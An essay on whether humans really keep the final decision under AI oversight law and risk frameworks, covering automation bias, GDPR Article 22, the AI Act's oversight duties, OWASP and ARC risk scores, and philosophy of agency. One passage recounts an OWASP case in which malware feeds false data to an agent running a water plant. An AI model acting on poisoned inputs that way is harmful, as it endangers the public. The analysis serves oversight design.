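# The Assumption That Humans Keep the Final Decision in AI Risk and Governance Frameworks

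## What it means for a person to have the final decision

An AI risk framework sets out how a state, a standards body or a company identifies, rates and manages the risks of artificial intelligence. Most such frameworks, like most laws on AI, assume that a person makes the final decision and that the machine only contributes to it. Software may score a loan application or mark a suspicious patch on a scan, but a loan officer or a doctor decides what happens next. The person's role is usually called human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence how the system runs or what effects it has. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

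A final decision can be defined as one that takes effect unless someone with authority changes it. Even under this definition, "final" has three meanings, and a person's decision can be final in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of "final"

A decision can be final because nobody acts on the case afterwards, because it is binding and fixes what people may or must do, or because it cannot be undone.

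American administrative law distinguishes between ending a decision process and having legal effect. In *Army Corps v. Hawkes* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated a test from *Bennett v. Spear* for when a government agency's action is final. The action must complete the agency's decision process, and it must also determine rights or obligations or carry legal consequences. A closing letter of advice could end the process without changing anyone's rights. The test does not require the action to be irreversible, and finality in this sense is what allows a court to review the action and possibly overturn it.

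A person can make the final, binding decision too late. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system selects people for arrest and search, and officers release some of them after reviewing the case themselves. The officer's decision to release is final and binding, but it comes after the arrest and cannot undo it.

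A decision can be binding even if someone else can later replace it. A caseworker's award of a benefit, for example, binds the agency from the day she makes it, though a tribunal may replace it a month later.

### Final and right

A decision can be final in all three senses and still be wrong. The classic explanation is in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answers the view that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. He describes a game in which the players keep score themselves, each applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can. They then appoint an official scorer whose rulings nobody may challenge. The players' own counts no longer affect the result, but the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run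 counts even though he has made a mistake.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer can't make a mistake in that game, because no other rule determines what the score should be.

One person can review a decision, and another can review that review, but the chain has to end with some authority, who is also fallible. Some decision will therefore always stand without further review, and the assumption that humans keep the final decision is the claim that a person makes that decision. The claim that this person will catch the machine's errors needs separate evidence, although people often confuse the two.

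Hart also allows that a game can change while people keep calling it by the old name. An occasional bad ruling doesn't stop a game from being cricket. But if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and everyone accepts his rulings, they are playing "scorer's discretion", a different game in which the score is whatever he says it is. A benefits office could change in the same way. If officers confirm a system's output whatever the file contains, people are in practice entitled to whatever the system outputs, even though no legislature has amended the statute.

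Not everyone accepts Hart's distinction. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". Fisher (2022), in *The Claim of Judicial Finality in the United States*, disputes the premise of that line, denying that the facts support the Court's finality. Kristan raises a more technical objection in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*. If a binding ruling can be legally incorrect, then it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct, which looks like a contradiction.

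*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on legal argument, explains how a final decision can still be wrong. When a judge pronounces someone guilty, the declaration makes him guilty for legal purposes, but the judge also asserts that he is guilty under the law, which may be false. The declaration holds until someone with the power to set it aside does so, and the falsity of the assertion is a reason to do so. Kristan (2018), in *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, says instead that final decisions are not legally fallible, and that critics are really attacking the presumption that a ruling agrees with authoritative legal sources. This disagreement matters little for AI oversight. On either account, a person who loses a case can appeal to something other than the decision-maker's word, whether the decision-maker was an official, a machine, or an official repeating a machine's output.

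### A description, a rule and a promise

People use the sentence "machine decisions are not final" for three different jobs. (In the singular it is also the title of Urbanomic's *Machine Decision is Not Final* (2025), an essay collection on AI in China.)

The statement that a person has the final decision can be a description, a rule or a promise about design. As a description, it means that people in a particular office or hospital review the outputs and sometimes change them, and case records can show that this is false. As a rule, it sets out what staff and suppliers must arrange, and it still applies when an office breaks it. As a promise about design, it means that the supplier will build the product a certain way, for example so that every output waits in a queue until someone releases it. An engineer can test that before the first real case arrives. If a stop button works but nobody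 ever presses it, the supplier has kept the promise but the description is false.

A rule that gives people the final decision does not show that they make it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. According to the EDPS, advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

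### The parts of the claim

Treated as a description, "a person has the final decision" breaks into six smaller claims, each of which can be true or false independently of most of the others:

1. A person acts after the machine has produced its output.
2. She can change the result.
3. She has the information she would need to tell a good output from a bad one.
4. She has the time and the skill to use that information.
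5. She is willing to disagree with the machine, and her employer permits it.
6. She acts before the harm is done.

Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list from a different starting point, the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. She needs causal power (an action that would avert the risk), epistemic access (the knowledge of when to take it), self-control (enough command of herself to carry it out) and fitting intentions (the wish to do so). They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all four.

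Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. An unattractive option, like halting a whole production line, still counts as real. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what effects each would have. Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through. An exhausted reviewer may be unable to do this, as may someone whose mind wanders during the dull job of watching a fleet of self-driving cars. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. An unmotivated reviewer lacks them, as does a racist who oversees a university admission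 system and pushes down applicants of colour whom it ranked highly.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Writers on meaningful human control ask related questions about whether a system tracks human reasons and whether its results trace back to a person who understood it. A little evidence suggests that people's perceptions of these components are connected. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern participants' perceptions, not their actual knowledge.

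The four conditions fit the six parts closely, with some gaps. Skill is missing from the conditions because Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a person meet them. They treat lack of time as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power, for instance when a person has only a split second to overwrite an output. Permission to disagree has no obvious place. The EDPS's summary of the four conditions replaces self-control with "agency" and describes operators who leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. That fear depends mostly on the employer, and an alert, well-rested operator can feel it as much as a tired one, so it seems better to list permission to disagree separately.

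The conditions for effective oversight do not require a person to act after the machine, and someone who signs off last on every output can still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as a form of oversight, so a person can be effective without acting on any individual output.

They add that effectiveness comes in degrees, but do not settle how much is enough in a given setting. A yes-or-no rule about whether a person "has the final decision" obscures that question.

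### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The standard terms for oversight describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs on its own while a person watches and can step in. A human in command decides whether and how anyone uses the system.

Writers do not distinguish these terms very well. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human in command as people keeping ultimate authority over the system, even when it acts autonomously. But its example is a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects them, which most people would call a human in the loop. Its example of a human on the loop is a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags the ones it can't handle. This works only if the system can recognise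 those cases. The EDPS counts that among the flawed assumptions about oversight, because a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built a mechanism for handing the case to a person.

In the on-the-loop arrangement, the machine's output takes effect unless someone changes it. By the definition at the start, that output is therefore the final decision in every case the supervisor lets pass. Choosing not to step in could also count as a decision, which seems fair for a case she looked at but much less fair for one of several thousand she never saw.

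Decision support is a system that recommends or scores while a person formally decides. Its safety depends largely on what the person does with the recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition on which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and they point out that this is most likely with systems that work well. If a system is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on other things, and after a long run without bad consequences people may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. A more accurate system can therefore make a person less able to catch the errors that remain.

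The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system operates autonomously and to put safeguards around it accordingly. It doesn't claim that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker.

### One welfare claim under four arrangements

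In a hypothetical case, a cleaner with irregular hours claims housing support. Under the rule, she qualifies for any month in which she earned less than a set limit. The system divides her yearly income by twelve, finds her above the limit for March, and outputs a refusal. Her payslips show that she earned almost nothing that month. The output is wrong in Hart's sense because there is a rule and the system has misapplied it.

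In the first case, the machine recommends a decision, and a caseworker opens the file, sees the recommendation and the payslips, and writes the decision herself. All six parts of the claim can hold here. The main danger is that she reads "refuse" before she reads the payslips, and then searches them for reasons to refuse. One remedy Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show her the recommendation only after she has made up her own mind.

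Now suppose a person approves. The system drafts the refusal letter and puts it in a queue with several hundred others. The officer's screen shows the yearly total but no payslips, and she has to file a report if she changes a draft. She acts after the machine, she can change the result, and the cleaner hasn't yet lost anything. But she has neither the information nor the time to check the draft, and having to file a report gives her a reason to leave it alone. She clicks "confirm", and the refusal is officially her decision. Economists would say that she has formal authority but lacks real authority.

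More information would not necessarily make this arrangement work. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices, which staff were formally responsible for reviewing. According to the EDPS, the staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to override the system, but management targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The review failed because staff were not willing to disagree with the system.

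In a third version, the system refuses the claim at once and a person hears appeals. When the cleaner appeals, an officer with the payslips, enough time and no targets to meet sees the mistake and reverses it. This officer has nearly everything that the one with the queue lacked, and a claimant might well prefer this arrangement to one where an officer clicks "confirm" on every file. But the reversal comes three months later, and although the agency can pay the arrears, it can't give the cleaner back the flat she lost in the meantime. The appeals officer also sees only the claims that someone contests, so if a neighbour with the same payslips never appealed, the system's refusal would stand.

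In the last case, no person takes part in the individual decision. The system refuses the claim, reconsiders it automatically and closes the file. People are involved only in buying the system and choosing its formula. British law has long allowed something similar. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 permits computers to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation, although the barristers' magazine Counsel warns that a lack of oversight by a human decision-maker may still amount to an unlawful delegation of authority. Such an officer may have full control of the system and can correct the formula so that later claims are decided correctly. But the cleaner's claim for March stays refused, because no person decided it and no person will review it.

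## How laws and risk frameworks assume a human decision-maker

Many governments go further than the British benefits rule and ask that a person take part in the decision itself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents from 2001 to 2021 that do so in some form.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic papers and news stories, and looked up the documentation for two controversial kinds of American risk tool. One kind predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. The other, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home because of neglect or abuse. He kept the 41 documents that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight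 are official guidance and ten concern the American tools.

He then coded the documents inductively, drawing his categories from the texts instead of fixing them in advance. He looked for each document's central principle on human oversight and identified three principles across the set.

| Central principle | Documents | Laws or bills among them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
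| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 | The user guide to COMPAS, a criminal risk tool |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The proportions are weak evidence of how common each approach is. Eleven of the 20 documents in the "solely" group are two EU data protection laws and the national laws of eight member states and the United Kingdom, and several of the rest follow the GDPR's model. All ten documents on the American tools fall into the discretion group, and Green had searched for them specifically. He also says he coded the documents himself. He notes that the shared wording made the documents easier to sort, but it also means that the 41 documents reflect far fewer than 41 independent judgments about human oversight.

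Green found that none of the seven documents in the "meaningful" group defines the word precisely. Together, they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on its output. Green's list doesn't mention whether the reviewer has enough time or acts before the harm is done.

Reading these policies can't show what happens in an office or whether a reviewer would notice a mistake. It also isn't a reliable guide to what the drafters believed, since an agency facing public criticism has a reason to stress its staff's discretion whether or not staff use it. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, but his evidence comes from experiments and from studies of police and judges.

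In these texts and others like them, the assumption of a human decision-maker can set the scope of a law, appear as a duty, lower a risk rating, or determine who is to blame.

### Scope

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

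Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it no longer applies once a person has a real part in the decision. This limit implies that a person's involvement makes special protection against the machine unnecessary, although the article doesn't state that people make good decisions, or even that they make most decisions.

Legal limits on automated decisions are older than the GDPR. France's 1978 data protection act barred courts from basing a ruling that assessed someone's conduct, even partly, on an automated profile of that person. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the second, weaker rule to the rest of the Union. It covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness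 or performance at work. The GDPR kept the word "solely" but dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate a person.

In its 1992 explanation of the draft Directive, the European Commission worried that a human decision-maker may give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective, and abdicate his own responsibility. A rule on "solely" automated decisions leaves out this case because a person is involved in the decision.

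Green also argues that the restriction changes nothing in many of the cases that cause public outcry, because courts and child welfare agencies, where the stakes are high, usually have a person making the final decision already. Green adds that an agency that wants to avoid the restriction has an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. European regulators have tried to prevent this through their interpretation of the law. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities advised that oversight counts only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator has likewise taken the view that rubber-stamping does not count. Courts have largely been left to decide how much involvement is enough.

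Countries that copied the GDPR did so to different degrees. In Green's survey, Argentina, Mauritius, Kenya and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default. Brazil, Bahrain, Uganda, Québec and a US Senate bill permit them but give the people affected certain protections. The most common protection, which Green counts in twelve of the texts, is a right to have a person review the decision afterwards, the arrangement under which the cleaner had to appeal.

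In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new version would list the conditions under which a solely automated decision is allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal is part of a separate bill on data rules, and the AI Act amendments that entered into force in July 2026 don't change Article 22.

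### Duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a more direct approach. Article 14 spells out what providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must do to make effective oversight possible. While a system is in use, its overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand and monitor.** They can grasp the system's capacities and limits and watch it closely enough to detect anomalies.
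- **Stay alert to automation bias.** They can "remain aware" of the tendency.
- **Interpret.** They can read the output correctly, using whatever tools are available for interpreting it.
- **Override.** They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Stop.** They can intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

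The override item comes closest to giving a person the final decision. But it gives her the power to override the system and doesn't require anyone to use that power, so under the earlier distinction, Article 14 requires a promise about design.

The Act requires people to make a decision, rather than just be able to make one, in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

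Compared with the six parts of the claim that a person has the final decision, the five abilities cover information and the power to change the result fairly well, but leave out time and the employer's permission to disagree. Article 26 partly addresses these omissions. Under it, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. That support could include time to read a file, although the article doesn't mention time.

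None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). So there is no compliance record for Article 14, and any view of how well it works is a prediction.

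### Automation bias in Article 14

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and the reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament went further in an opinion, warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment and that putting a human in the loop isn't feasible in every case, but the final text leaves out that explanation.

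One of their criticisms is that the Act requires too little. A provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and might conclude that a paragraph in the user manual is enough. But reliance on a system doesn't depend only on awareness. Halving a reviewer's workload, for example, may well make her less likely to defer to the system without teaching her anything about the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue against the minimal reading by pointing to the word "effectively" in Article 14. If oversight has to be effective, they argue, a provider must check whether its measures work, and a warning that changes nothing would not be enough.

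Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls how many cases a reviewer handles, how much training she gets, whether she answers for the outcome, and to some extent how tired she is. Psychologists have linked all of these to automation bias, yet Article 26 doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could read the two articles together and require deployers to act on the causes they control. That reading seems reasonable, but a deployer can't be sure in advance that a court would adopt it.

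Enforcement would be hard in any case. An authority could almost never tell from a single decision that a reviewer had deferred to the machine, because she might have reached the same answer alone. It would need to examine many decisions, or have an expert examine her working conditions and evidence such as time stamps showing that she approved each file in four seconds. It would also need to know the right answer.

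Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring system whose provider treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The overseer may still think it fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's percentage. If she lets the selection stand, an inspector can't tell from the numbers whether she deferred to the machine or used her judgment.

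A provider worried about liability could also design its system so that reviewers overrule it too often. Someone wrongly refused a loan is no better off because an overcautious officer made the mistake instead of software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may leave this unaddressed by choice, tolerating human error as long as it doesn't result in the machine making the decisions.

### Risk ratings

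Assuming that humans keep the final decision can also make a system count as less risky. According to Green, Allegheny County's human services department defended its screening tool by predicting few unintended harms "given workers' willingness to use their own discretion".

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system in one of the listed high-risk areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment. A third condition covers systems that look for patterns in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Before the system goes on sale, the provider itself judges whether it qualifies.

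Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it through automation bias. Article 14's warning about that bias applies only to high-risk systems. A provider that assumes the human assessor will stay independent can therefore take its system out of that category. The system is then no longer covered by the one provision that addresses the possibility that the assessor won't stay independent. This gap is limited because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and many systems that score applicants or claimants profile them.

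Voluntary scoring schemes build the same assumption into their scores. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. On autonomy, an agent gets 1 if a person is required for every action, 2 if it acts while a person can intervene, and 3 if it runs with no real-time oversight. ARC places decision support systems at the low end of autonomy because, by definition, "a human makes the final decision". A 3 on any one dimension is enough to put an agent in the high-risk tier.

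One of their examples is an agent that handles purchases and payments. It scores 2 on autonomy and 15 in total across twelve scores, and it falls in the medium tier. That rating assumes that a person can intervene in time. If the person sees each payment only after the money has gone, an assessor could fairly raise autonomy to 3. The average would rise only from 1.25 to 1.33, but that change alone would make the agent high-risk, and its owner could face outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to a regulator.

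### A risk score with and without the reviewer

The effect can be worked out more exactly with a scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used guidance on software security. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The system starts from a standard severity score for a technical flaw and raises it according to what the AI agent is able to do:

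Score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the severity of the flaw on its own, from 0 to 10. F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects how developed the known attacks are, and is 0.97 when someone has shown that an attack works. M is 1.00 when safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 when partial and 0.67 when strong. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium.

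In one of OWASP's cases, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false baseline data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant. The agent shuts off a city's water and starts decontamination. The flaw alone scores 6.9. The ten factors add up to 7.5, including a full point for autonomy because the agent acts on its own. No safeguards lower the score, and the result is 6.9 + 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 9.16, which OWASP rounds to 9.2.

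If the plant requires an operator to approve every command, the autonomy factor falls to 0.0, because it depends on whether the agent can act "without human co-sign". This lowers F to 6.5 and the score to 8.9. The score drops further if the assessor also counts the operator as a safeguard.

| Treatment of the operator | Autonomy | M | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator, or one who can't stop a bad command | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9.2 | Critical |
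| Her approval counts under autonomy only | 0.0 | 1.00 | 8.9 | High |
| It also counts as a partial safeguard | 0.0 | 0.83 | 7.3 | High |
| It also counts as a strong safeguard | 0.0 | 0.67 | 5.9 | Medium |

Whether any of the lower scores is right depends on what the operator can see. She will probably refuse if an independent gauge shows that the water is fine, and the plant is then safer. But if her screen shows the same false data that misled the agent, she has every reason to approve, and the same attack still cuts off the city's water even though its rating has fallen by one or two bands.

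OWASP is stricter about safeguards than about autonomy. A strong safeguard must be validated and enforceable under real operating conditions, and assessors should assume by default that there is none. An assessor who followed that advice would have to test the operator, ideally with false data, before reaching the bottom row. The autonomy factor requires only a signature. A full point of autonomy adds only 0.097 × (10 − B) before safeguards, or 0.3 in this case. OWASP warns against reading much into decimals but treats a change of band as meaningful, and 0.3 is enough to change the band here.

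Kandikatla and Radeljić propose that an organisation first assess how risky a system is and then choose the oversight to match, with closer human involvement for higher risks. This reverses the approach in which having a human reviewer lowers the risk score. Each approach makes sense alone, but combining them carelessly is circular. The reviewer lowers the score, the lower score suggests that light supervision is enough, and the organisation removes the reviewer who made the score low. To avoid this, the organisation can rate the system twice, first without the reviewer to decide how much oversight it needs, and then with her, counting only what she has been shown to catch.

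### Blame

International principles on AI tend to specify who is responsible for a decision, regardless of who or what made it. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) has the firmest wording, stating that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It allows people to cede control to a system in limited contexts, but treats the choice to do so as theirs, so humans remain in command even when they don't decide each case.

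Unlike the other uses of the assumption, this one can be true by stipulation. A legislature can make a hospital liable for every scan its software misreads without making any claim about who decided, much as it can make an owner liable for a dog. The hospital can be liable even if no doctor looked at any of the scans.

Holding the last person to review a case responsible for a bad outcome seems fair only if she could have prevented it. It therefore assumes that she had real control over the decision, which a blanket rule on liability need not assume. The international texts mostly avoid this problem. UNESCO wants responsibility to be attributable to people or to existing legal entities, which include companies. The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, hold "AI actors" accountable according to their roles, and those actors include organisations. The Council of Europe's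 2024 convention on AI leaves it to each state to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. None of these texts singles out the reviewer. Green argues that oversight policies do so in practice, because vendors and agencies can point to the official who had discretion. For example, the guide to COMPAS encourages staff to override a risk score "as appropriate", which could help the vendor shift blame to them when a score turns out to be badly wrong.

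### A framework that leaves the question open

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not assume that a human always makes the final decision. NIST published version 1.0 of the voluntary framework in January 2023. Its appendix on human-AI interaction describes arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully autonomous, in which a system may make decisions by itself, defer to an expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. The appendix also states that some systems may not need human oversight, such as software that improves video compression.

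The framework asks an organisation to work out which arrangement it has. The organisation should define who does what in overseeing the system, document how people will use and oversee the output, and document and assess its oversight processes. It should also have a working way to override or deactivate a system that behaves differently from what was intended, and assign someone to do it. A company could follow all of this and conclude that no person makes the final decision. It would then have to manage the risk on that basis, and could not count a nominal reviewer as a safeguard.

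## Whether a machine can make a decision: arguments from the philosophy of agency

An organisation that follows NIST's framework may find that no person makes the final decision in one of its processes. That doesn't mean a machine makes it, because there may be no decision at all, just as nobody decides that a river will flood. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to decide something, and "machine decisions are not final" means something different under each account.

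A hypothetical bank buys credit scores from an outside agency. The bank tells its loan officers to refuse anyone who scores below 60 out of 100, though an officer may lend anyway if she writes down a reason. Last year 1,000 applicants scored below 60, and the officers refused 996 of them. One of those refused was a plumber who scored 57 because the agency had put a namesake's unpaid debts in his file. Who or what decided to refuse him the loan?

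### Deciding as acting for a reason

Much modern philosophy of action starts from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry credits them with a "standard conception" of action. On this conception, something a person does is an action only if it is intentional under some description or, in a later variant, if an intentional action generates it. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, which combines a goal with a view about how to reach it. Davidson's work then supplied a causal theory, on which an action is intentional if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. Requiring the right kind of cause excludes accidents, such as when a man means to smash a vase but trembles so much at the thought that he knocks it over.

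A credit score seems to have no desires or beliefs, so on this theory it decides nothing. Many people would add that a decision-maker must be able to answer for what she does. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats accountability as a fairly uncontroversial part of the concept of moral agency. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give a practical version of the point in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she doesn't. An AI agent may answer the same question well, but nothing guarantees that the conversation will change how it behaves. Baum, Kiener and colleagues conclude that the person who gives the agent its task remains answerable for what it does, even when she is not at fault.

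The causal theory alone doesn't exclude machines, though. According to the theory, a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, which doesn't require a biological body. Davidson thought that only humans have the relevant attitudes, because having them requires competence in a language. His argument excludes dogs, but it is less clear that it excludes software that can hold a conversation. A follower of Davidson could reply that producing sentences isn't the competence he meant.

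If machines never decide anything, then "machine decisions are not final" is true by definition, because there are no machine decisions. The bank doesn't have to do anything to make the statement true, so it protects nobody, including the plumber, who still has no loan.

The standard conception also defines human action broadly enough to include things people do unknowingly. In a familiar example, someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, and alerting him is still something she did. In the same way, a loan officer who clicks "confirm" to clear her queue has refused the plumber, whether or not she thought about him. She even had a reason, since the score was below 60 and the guidance was to refuse. The bank could truthfully tell him that a person decided his case for a reason, even though nobody had opened his file.

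### Deciding at a level of description

Theories built on beliefs and desires look too demanding for simple organisms, and some philosophers allow for more basic kinds of agency. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set mental states aside altogether. They begin with a level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer tracks when describing a system. At a given level, an agent meets three criteria:

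- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether an agent scored the plumber therefore depends on the agency's software. A fixed formula that awards points for steady income and a clean record responds to each application, but it does nothing between applications and never alters its own weights, so it meets only the first criterion. If the software adjusts its weights every night using new repayment data, it meets all three, at least for someone who sees only applications and scores. An engineer who can read the training code sees a fixed procedure for adjusting the weights, so at her level the rules never change.

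A supplier that wanted to deny that its product decides anything could therefore choose to describe it at the engineer's level. This is less of a problem if the reason for asking determines which level to use. The plumber deals with the system through his application and his score, so whether the bank has handed his case to an agent matters to him at that level.

Floridi and Sanders also separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They define morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it. Such an agent needs no free will and bears no responsibility. They acknowledge that this greatly enlarges the class of moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents (2008)* uses the same levels of abstraction to show how people and computers differ, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself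 could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

If software can decide, "machine decisions are not final" becomes a rule about what must happen after the software decides, and a bank can break that rule. The bank could write it as a measurable threshold: no refusal goes out until an officer has opened the file and had the chance to change the result. A single refusal letter sent automatically before an officer's review would violate it. The plumber is better off with this version because he can complain that the bank broke its rule.

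### Deciding as what explains the outcome

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, proposed a test based on prediction. We take what he called the "intentional stance" towards something when we explain its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and goals. He counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. A volcano fails the test because we can predict it better with physics.

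*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) considers companies and machines together. For List, an agent must have states that represent how things are and what it wants, and be able to act on them. Economists predict firms by treating them as profit-seekers, and scholars of international relations treat countries as players in a game. List argues that if our best theories can't explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional justification for thinking it is one. He treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thinks agency consists in being predictable in this way.

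These conditions resemble the beliefs and desires in Davidson's theory, yet List concludes that some AI systems meet them. The dispute about machines is therefore more about whether anything inside a machine counts as a belief or a goal than about what acting is. List reserves the phrase "genuine decision-makers" for systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own or operate fairly freely in uncontrolled surroundings. He thinks some weaker systems are better seen as advanced tools.

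List's work on groups also raises a difficulty for the assumption that a person makes the final decision, even when no machine takes part. He and the philosopher Philip Pettit have shown that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the bank sends applications for large loans to a committee of three. The committee votes separately on whether the applicant has enough income, a clean record and an adequate deposit, and it lends if each condition gets a majority.

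| | Enough income? | Clean record? | Adequate deposit? | Would lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee, by majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The committee approves the loan even though all three members would refuse it. People cast every vote, but the result isn't any one person's decision. Anyone writing a rule that "a human decides" has to specify whether a committee's decision counts as a human one.

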